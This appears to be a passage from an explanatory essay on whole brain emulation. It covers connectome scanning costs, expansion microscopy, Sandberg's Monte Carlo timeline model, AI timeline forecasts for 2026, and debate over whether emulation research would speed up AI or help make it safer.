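The MICrONS project, which began in 2016, produced the largest dense synaptic map of a mammal's brain so far. The map covers one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, and contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or about 4,400 synapses per neuron. The Fugaku simulation had 2,900 per neuron, only about two-thirds of the number one would expect from this map, and those synapses may also have been in the wrong places.

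MICrONS is especially valuable because it combines wiring and activity from one animal, which very few datasets do. Before removing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 excitatory neurons in the awake mouse, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes each. A modeller can therefore use the wiring map to predict how a cell will respond, then check the prediction against that cell's recorded activity.

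The map is far from finished. The software that traced the neurons through the microscope images sometimes cut a cell in two or joined parts of different cells, so people have to check its work. By January 2025 they had corrected the axons, the long output fibres, of only about 1,700 neurons. Correcting just the nearby branches of one axon takes about 40 hours and costs around $400 at outsourced wages.

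Researchers have also imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. The sample is less than a millionth of a human brain, but it contains some 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and imaging it produced 1.4 petabytes of data. When the data were first released, people had fully checked 104 of the cells.

### What a complete scan would cost

Researchers usually map synapses by cutting the brain into very thin slices and imaging them with electron microscopes. If each voxel, or image cube, is 10 nanometres per side, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. The fastest electron microscopes use 91 beams and image up to 200 million voxels per second in continuous use. Twenty of these microscopes would take about four years to image the whole brain, and the images would fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes.

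Cost estimates vary widely. A high-end microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again, so twenty microscopes would cost $20 million to $400 million in total. Zanichelli and colleagues give hourly rates of $1,000 to $5,000, which would put the same work at $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion. Proofreading could add $1 billion or more.

A human brain is about 2,400 times larger. Zanichelli and his co-authors cite one estimate that imaging it would take 30,000 electron microscopes a decade. The microscopes would cost $15 billion to $300 billion. The images would take up more than 2 zettabytes before compression, while the world's total digital storage was about 16 zettabytes in 2025.

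Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper than electron microscopy. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells in water, which enlarges the tissue evenly until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish its synapses. In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used a version called LICONN to map a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. On a standard microscope, LICONN is slower than electron microscopy. But the ExA-SPIM light microscope records 56 times as many voxels per second, at a coarser resolution, and costs $175,000 to $250,000. The table shows what combining LICONN with ExA-SPIM could achieve.

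| Method | Microscope-years for a mouse brain | Microscope-years for a human brain | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 80 | 190,000 | In use |
| LICONN on a standard microscope | 370 | 890,000 | Tested on tiny samples |
| LICONN with optics as fast as ExA-SPIM | 7 | 16,000 | Not yet demonstrated |

If the combination worked, the microscopes needed to scan a whole brain in a year would cost under $2 million for a mouse and about $3 billion to $4 billion for a human. Preparing the tissue would add a lot to both costs. Nobody has expanded anything close to a whole human brain, and small distortions could make it impossible to follow a thin axon from one block of tissue to the next.

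Expansion also preserves molecules that electron microscopes don't show. LICONN can label proteins that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses, and others that mark gap junctions, which the fly connectomes don't include. With these labels, modellers would have to guess less about what each connection does.

Proofreading is getting cheaper too. In 2025 Januszewski and colleagues introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that joins fragments of neurons and checks whether the resulting shapes are plausible. With high-quality images, it lets a proofreader handle 84 times as much tissue. If the same gain applied to the $400 cost of proofreading an axon, that cost would fall to about $5, and proofreading the 8.6 million neurons of a mouse's neocortex would cost about $40 million.

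The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make tracing errors less harmful. It uses viruses to give neurons different combinations of 18 proteins. Each protein is either present or absent, so there are up to 262,144 combinations. Software can use these labels to recognise two distant fragments as parts of one cell, even if the tissue between them is damaged. In a test on mouse hippocampus, the labels made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. But the viruses still miss many cells, and labelling a human brain this way would mean treating the person before death.

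### Activity is harder to measure than wiring

Even a perfect synaptic connectome would lack many of the numbers a simulation needs. In a fly or a fish, researchers can hope to find them by recording and disturbing most of the cells. In a mouse, the best methods record at most a million neurons at once, about 1% of the brain, and measure each only twice per second. These methods use light, which scatters too much in brain tissue to reach the deeper cells.

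In humans, a probe inserted during surgery can record about 100 neurons at a time, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible. Researchers can spend years imaging dead tissue, but they would have to record a living brain all at once, without damaging it.

One proposal is to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure and molecules. Researchers would learn the relationship in small animals, where they can measure all three, and then apply it to scans of larger brains. There is some evidence that this can work. In 2021 Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses with an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. Nobody has shown that a scan can also reveal how a synapse will change with experience,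 which an emulation must reproduce in order to learn.

### How much would a region-level model save?

A region-level model needs about a billion times less arithmetic and memory than a model with five segments per neuron. Its data would come from brain scanners that hospitals already own instead of thousands of microscopes, and the person would survive the scan.

Simulating regions instead of cells removes most of the difficulty of predicting brain signals, apparently with little loss, since human-scale cellular models have not yet shown that their extra detail improves the predictions. It does little to make copying a person easier, because the simpler scan omits the synapses that probably hold the person's memories.

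For reproducing general human ability, modeling regions instead of cells saves less than the cost of scanning a whole brain suggests. A cell-by-cell emulation of a generic human brain wouldn't need a complete scan of anyone either. Its builders could map small samples from many brain areas and many people, then generate the rest of the wiring from the patterns they found. The emulation would need tens of thousands of chips, which large AI companies already have. The builders would still lack accurate rules for how human synapses and cells change with experience. A region-level model wouldn't avoid this problem, because it also has to learn.

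## What does this imply for when and how human-level machine intelligence arrives?

Engineers could try to build a machine with a human's general mental abilities by copying a brain cell by cell, by assembling models of its regions, or by developing AI that uses little or no brain data. These routes face different obstacles, so a delay on one need not delay the others. Copying cells depends mostly on measurements that nobody can yet make. Assembling regions takes much less measurement but requires knowing what each region computes. Developing AI requires neither, and it has progressed much faster.

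### Kurzweil's forecast, twenty years on

Kurzweil expected models of brain regions to lead to human-level AI. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he called it "conservative" to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He wrote that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen regions and that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year. He predicted that AI engineers would learn the brain's methods from the models and add those methods to their toolkit, and that machines would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. In an interview with the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity (2006), he gave the year as 2029.

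The first part of the forecast failed by Kurzweil's own standard, because he wanted models that gave engineers methods they could use. The 68-region models cover the whole cortex and would count as effective if they only had to predict recordings, but their population equations don't supply those methods. Researchers have working functional models of only a few regions, such as the early stages of hearing. A reader who commented on the forecast at Econlib (2005) had called Kurzweil too optimistic, pointing out that nobody understood the workings of many important drugs, let alone the conscious mind.

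His hardware forecasts had mixed results. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected that speed to cost $1,000 by 2020, but an H100 chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and performs only about 10¹⁵ operations per second, even on the matrix arithmetic that suits it best.

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI has held up much better. In 2024 he told Science Friday that he was keeping 2029, although it would probably happen sooner. If it happens by then, he will have been right about the date but largely wrong about the method, so his success would not be evidence that modelling brain regions works.

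### How a model turns uncertainty about detail into dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when human emulation might arrive without first deciding how much detail it needs. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, so that the spread of the answers reflects the uncertainty in the inputs. Each of Sandberg's 100,000 runs went roughly as follows:

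1. Choose the necessary level of detail at random. The most likely choice is around level 5 of the eleven-level scale, where each neuron has many segments. Look up the computing power that this level requires.
2. Choose a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a possible future trend in the price of computing. Find the year in which the budget will buy enough power.
3. Choose a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to begin. Add the time needed to develop the scanner, typically about a decade, and separately the much less certain time needed to turn scans into working models.
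4. Take the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

Suppose a run selects a budget of $100 million and level 5, which requires 10²² operations per second. Each dollar must then buy 10¹⁴ operations per second. If computers reach that price in 2060, scanning is ready in 2037, and the neuroscience is ready in 2050, the emulation arrives in 2060.

The table gives Sandberg's results for three ways of projecting the price of computing, counting only the runs in which emulation arrives. The last row is a rough calculation, explained below, using the same rules but assuming region-level detail is enough.

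| Version | A quarter of runs arrive by | Half by | Three-quarters by | Runs in which computing never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing improves, then levels off | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
| The same, with an older set of price data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Computing improves exponentially without limit | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |
| Region-level detail is enough | 2039 | 2051 | 2067 | None |

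The dates depend heavily on the projected price of computing. *Computing cost floor soon*, a response to an early version of the paper, objected that the model had costs approaching a permanent floor by about 2040. When Sandberg instead fitted an exponential curve with no floor, the median date for emulation moved half a century later rather than earlier, because the curve followed the slow long-term trend and missed the faster progress since 2000.

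Sandberg described the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses, but it is still useful for seeing which guesses matter. In the main version, hardware arrived last in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

### How the dates move if regions are enough

Sandberg did not run a region-level version, but his rules can be used to make a rough one. Computers have been fast enough for Sandberg and Bostrom's finest region-level model since 2008, and hospital scanners can already map the connections between regions. Under his rules, the date therefore depends only on when serious work begins and how long the neuroscience takes.

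For the last row of the table, the starting year is equally likely to be any year from 2014 to 2044. The time for neuroscience follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and Sandberg's standard deviation of 30, with negative values made positive. The mean is an assumption taken from his figure for scanning. A mean of 0 years would put the median at about 2050, and a mean of 20 years would put it at about 2055. In this row, the chance of success before 2040 is about 25%, up from 2.4% in Sandberg's main version.

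So if regions are enough, the median moves about 13 years earlier, a modest gain considering how much less computing power the model needs. Even this probably overstates the gain, because under Sandberg's rules the neuroscience takes the same amount of time at every level of detail, while a coarser model needs more theory. The gain would disappear if working out what each region does took 13 years longer than interpreting a detailed scan.

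Success by this route could also be more sudden. Sandberg pointed out that when hardware is the last obstacle, emulations of smaller animals give years of warning. But when neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough can follow a long period of apparent stagnation, and the computers to exploit it already exist. If a functional model of a human brain needed 10¹⁵ operations per second and ran efficiently on AI chips, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could run about 100,000 copies at once, compared with only two to ten cell-by-cell emulations.

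### What emulation researchers expect now

Schons, who led the 2025 survey of the field, gives the most specific recent dates in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). He expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or larval zebrafish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) also puts human emulation "a few decades away".

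In more than three-quarters of the successful runs in Sandberg's main version, human emulation arrives later than Schons's date. Schons works on emulation and has consulted others who do, so the date may not represent the views of neuroscientists in general. Researchers who build functional models have not always expected faster progress. Eliasmith's team had already built Spaun when he proposed a fifty-year timeline for artificial minds in *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015).

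AI might speed all this up. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, asks how soon emulation could follow if superintelligent AI did the research. Its author worked with an AI model, which wrote most of the appendices, and presents the figures as rough. The main steps have to happen largely in sequence:

- Finding the rules by which neurons respond and learn would take 3 to 12 months, partly because neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature.
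- Scanning a mouse, emulating it and checking its behaviour would take 2 to 4 months.
- Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. Even 7 months would require almost everything to work the first time and around $10 billion of spending on equipment. Superintelligence could not remove the delay entirely, because cells take time to grow and chemicals take time to soak through tissue. The builders also can't skip the mouse stage, because scanning destroys the brain. If they later found that they had failed to record an important molecule, they couldn't scan the same brain again.

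A region-level model would need no destructive scan, so superintelligent AI might help researchers build one sooner. But by then the model would no longer be a route to human-level machine intelligence, because the AI would already have passed that level.

### AI's lead in late 2026

Forecasts for AI are now in years rather than decades. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI and employ the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

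Their main new evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

The exact year is uncertain. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland and his colleagues work, has changed its forecasts repeatedly. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member's median date for a lesser milestone, fully automated coding, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a reply to the November forecast, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

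The order in which AI and human brain emulation will arrive is much less uncertain than the dates. Even Schons's optimistic date for human emulation is about twenty years after 2027, so AI could take a decade longer than Lifland's group expects and still arrive first. If AI arrives soon, emulation may come earlier than Schons's date, because superhuman AI researchers could work on it. But Schons doubts that AI's help will compound across dozens of slow physical steps.

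### What language models show about regions

Large language models are the best evidence that a machine can have a broad range of human abilities without simulating a brain's cells or regions. Developers train them largely to predict text, and their layers don't correspond to brain regions such as the hippocampus or visual cortex. Schons compares them to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames instead of muscles and feathers.

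The success of language models suggests that neurons aren't essential for storing what a mind learns, but it gives no reason to think that a brain model with a few numbers per region would be enough. A region-level model averages over the cells in each region, and language models don't get their abilities by averaging. According to Schons, leading models in late 2025 had around a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A map of 360 brain areas has at most 129,240 connections, so a language model of that size has nearly eight million times as many adjustable numbers.

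Language models also learn a great deal from text that people wrote and very little from data about brains. A region-level model fitted to brain scans has no source of knowledge comparable to that text.

A modeller could avoid both problems by putting a large artificial network in each region and training the whole system on text, images and experience. To find out whether the brain's layout had helped, researchers could train a second machine of the same size on the same data, but with the connections between its regions shuffled. If the second machine did equally well, the layout hadn't helped, and the first machine would be an ordinary AI system whose parts were named after brain regions.

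### How much AI owes to neuroscience

The idea of an artificial neural network came from the brain. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* tries to estimate how much neuroscience has contributed to AI by sorting 20 important innovations according to how directly neuroscience led to them. Two have a strong connection: the neural network and the convolutional network, a design for recognising images that drew on studies of vision. Five have a weak connection, including attention, which lets a network focus on the relevant parts of its input. The other 13 have none. They include backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, and the transformer, the design behind most language models.

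Even the weak connections between neuroscience and AI may be misleading. Richard Sutton developed temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from errors in predicted reward, from behavioural psychology and mathematics in 1988. The method is a famous link between the fields because dopamine neurons seem to signal such errors, but Wolfram Schultz's findings on dopamine came nearly a decade later. The memo also cites the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman, who argues that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience. Neuroscientists do use a lot of AI. In The Transmitter's *Special Report 2025* (2025), AI and deep learning featured prominently in their answers about the most transformative tools of the past five years.

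The memo estimates that neuroscience now speeds up AI progress by about 3%, though it gives zero as the most likely figure. Counting innovations is crude because it gives the neural network the same weight as any one refinement built on it. The count is a better guide to the recent past. All the innovations with a strong connection to neuroscience date from before 1990, and none from the past ten years has even a weak one.

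A single large discovery could still change this. Suppose current methods stop improving, and neuroscientists have a 20% chance per decade of finding a missing principle that saves AI researchers five years. The expected saving is then one year per decade, or 10%. The Allen Institute suggests that emulating the brain could lead to AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy.

### The worry that partial success would speed up AI

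Some people who worry about dangerous AI have opposed emulation research because it might produce useful discoveries long before a faithful emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a forum post, argues that solving the whole problem would be wonderful, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad. Engineers can use a principle from the brain without copying the rest, so partial success would give them more capable AI but no emulated human to help control it.

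Kurzweil hoped for this when he wrote of expanding the toolkit. It applies especially to functional models of regions. AI developers could immediately use a program that learned as flexibly as the hippocampus, but they would learn little from a map of synapses until someone worked out what the circuit did. One commenter on the same post mostly agreed with it but made an exception for mapping whole brains, which he thought could be beneficial.

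The worry was stronger when human-level AI seemed to need a new idea. Now that AI is advancing quickly without help from brain models, an extra contribution from them would make less difference. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AI forward by about a day, assuming this is 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience funding and neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress. These inputs are guesses, but even if the estimate were ten times too low, AI would arrive only about ten days sooner. The effect could be much larger if current AI methods stalled and the missing principle came from the brain.

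### Could emulations make AI safer?

Supporters see emulation as a way to get powerful digital minds that are human from the start. Many copies of a trusted person could do safety research or supervise AI. More ambitiously, an emulation might improve its own intelligence and then prevent other AI from causing a catastrophe. Others would study an emulation as a working example of human values.

The memo's main objection is that the most dangerous period may be over before anyone can build an emulation. Another objection is cost. At $2 an hour for each chip, a typical emulation on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. It might run at up to five times human speed, so the equivalent of an hour of human work would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional and even less for AI.

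The author also doubts that an emulation would be especially trustworthy. Drugs and small genetic differences can change a person's mood and judgement, so an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might behave as though it were drunk or insane. Raising its intelligence would be a far bigger change than a drug or a small genetic difference. Researchers also have more experience testing language models and inspecting their internal states than they have with emulations.

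That last comparison seems too favourable to language models. An emulation would be software too, so researchers could record all of its activity, and people have long experience of judging human character. Access to a language model's internal states has not made it easy to tell what the model will do. But this reply depends on the emulation being accurate, which would be hard to establish in the time available, and it does not overcome the problem of timing.

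Emulation could arrive in time if governments agreed to halt AI development. The memo includes a simple calculation of how much earlier research would help in that case. Let *h* be the chance per month that the agreement collapses, *T* the number of months needed to build an emulation, and *Δ* the number of months that earlier research saves. The saving matters only if the agreement survives until the emulation is ready but would have collapsed during the extra wait. The chance of this is approximately

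*h* × *Δ* × e^(−*hT*)

If *h* is very small, the agreement lasts and the delay does little harm. If *h* is large, the agreement collapses too early for the research to help. The chance is highest when *h* is 1/*T*. If *T* is 12 months and *Δ* is 0.3 months (the author's estimate for a $100 million investment), that maximum is about 0.9%.

The paper reduces this to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful and a 10% chance that countries would agree to a halt. If having emulations in time lowered the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the investment would lower it by about three in a million. Raising both 10% chances to 50% would make the result 25 times larger.

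Schons began working on emulation mainly because he hoped it would make AI safer. He writes that he is now less certain of this, given how fast AI is developing, and gives more weight to its value for science and medicine.

Region-level models might reduce the computing power needed to simulate a brain, though perhaps only after a cellular emulation exists. Researchers could use the emulation to generate unlimited recordings of each region's spikes, then train a less computationally demanding network to reproduce them. The memo suggests that this could be fairly quick if the brain divides cleanly into regions. It also suggests that copying how a person's beliefs and memories change over months or years may be harder, because the emulation might have to run for that long to supply the training data.

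A region-level model built without a cellular emulation would lack the memories and character that make a particular person trustworthy, and nobody knows whether it would develop human values. Its builders would have to test its behaviour and goals as they would with any other AI.
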